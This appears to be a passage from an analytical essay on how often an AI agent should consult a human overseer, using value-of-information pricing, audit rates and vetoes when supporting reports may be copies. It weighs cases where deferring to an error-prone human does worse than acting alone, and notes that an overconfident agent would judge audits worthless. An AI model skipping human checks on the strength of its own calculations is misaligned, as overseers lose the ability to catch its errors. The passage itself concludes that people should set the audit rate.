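Audits use few resources, but they work slowly. If the reports are copies, about 37 bad actions go ahead on average before the second veto. That may be acceptable if people can reverse the damage, but not if one bad action could be catastrophic. Valuing the check for the worst case protects the agent from the start, but is most wasteful when the reports are independent. If the agent can never rule out copying, no number of favourable reports will bring the value of the check below 3.33, so it will keep asking.

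There is a good case for using value of information alone to decide when to check with a person, if the agent's probabilities have proved accurate. Each unnecessary check in the example wastes 0.54, and if people can answer only a few questions, it may also take the place of a more important one. When the four reports really are independent, an agent that defers to someone who is wrong more than 4.5% of the time does worse than one that acts alone.

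Plain pricing can also justify audits if the agent looks beyond the current decision. A veto prevents one bad action, but it also suggests that the reports are copies, which affects hundreds of later decisions. A check considered alone is worthwhile only if the chance of copying, given the reports, is above 19%. Over the 1,000 decisions, auditing 5% and checking everything after two vetoes is worthwhile if that chance is above about 4%. But an agent that assigns copying zero probability will calculate that the audits aren't worthwhile, so somebody else has to set the audit rate.
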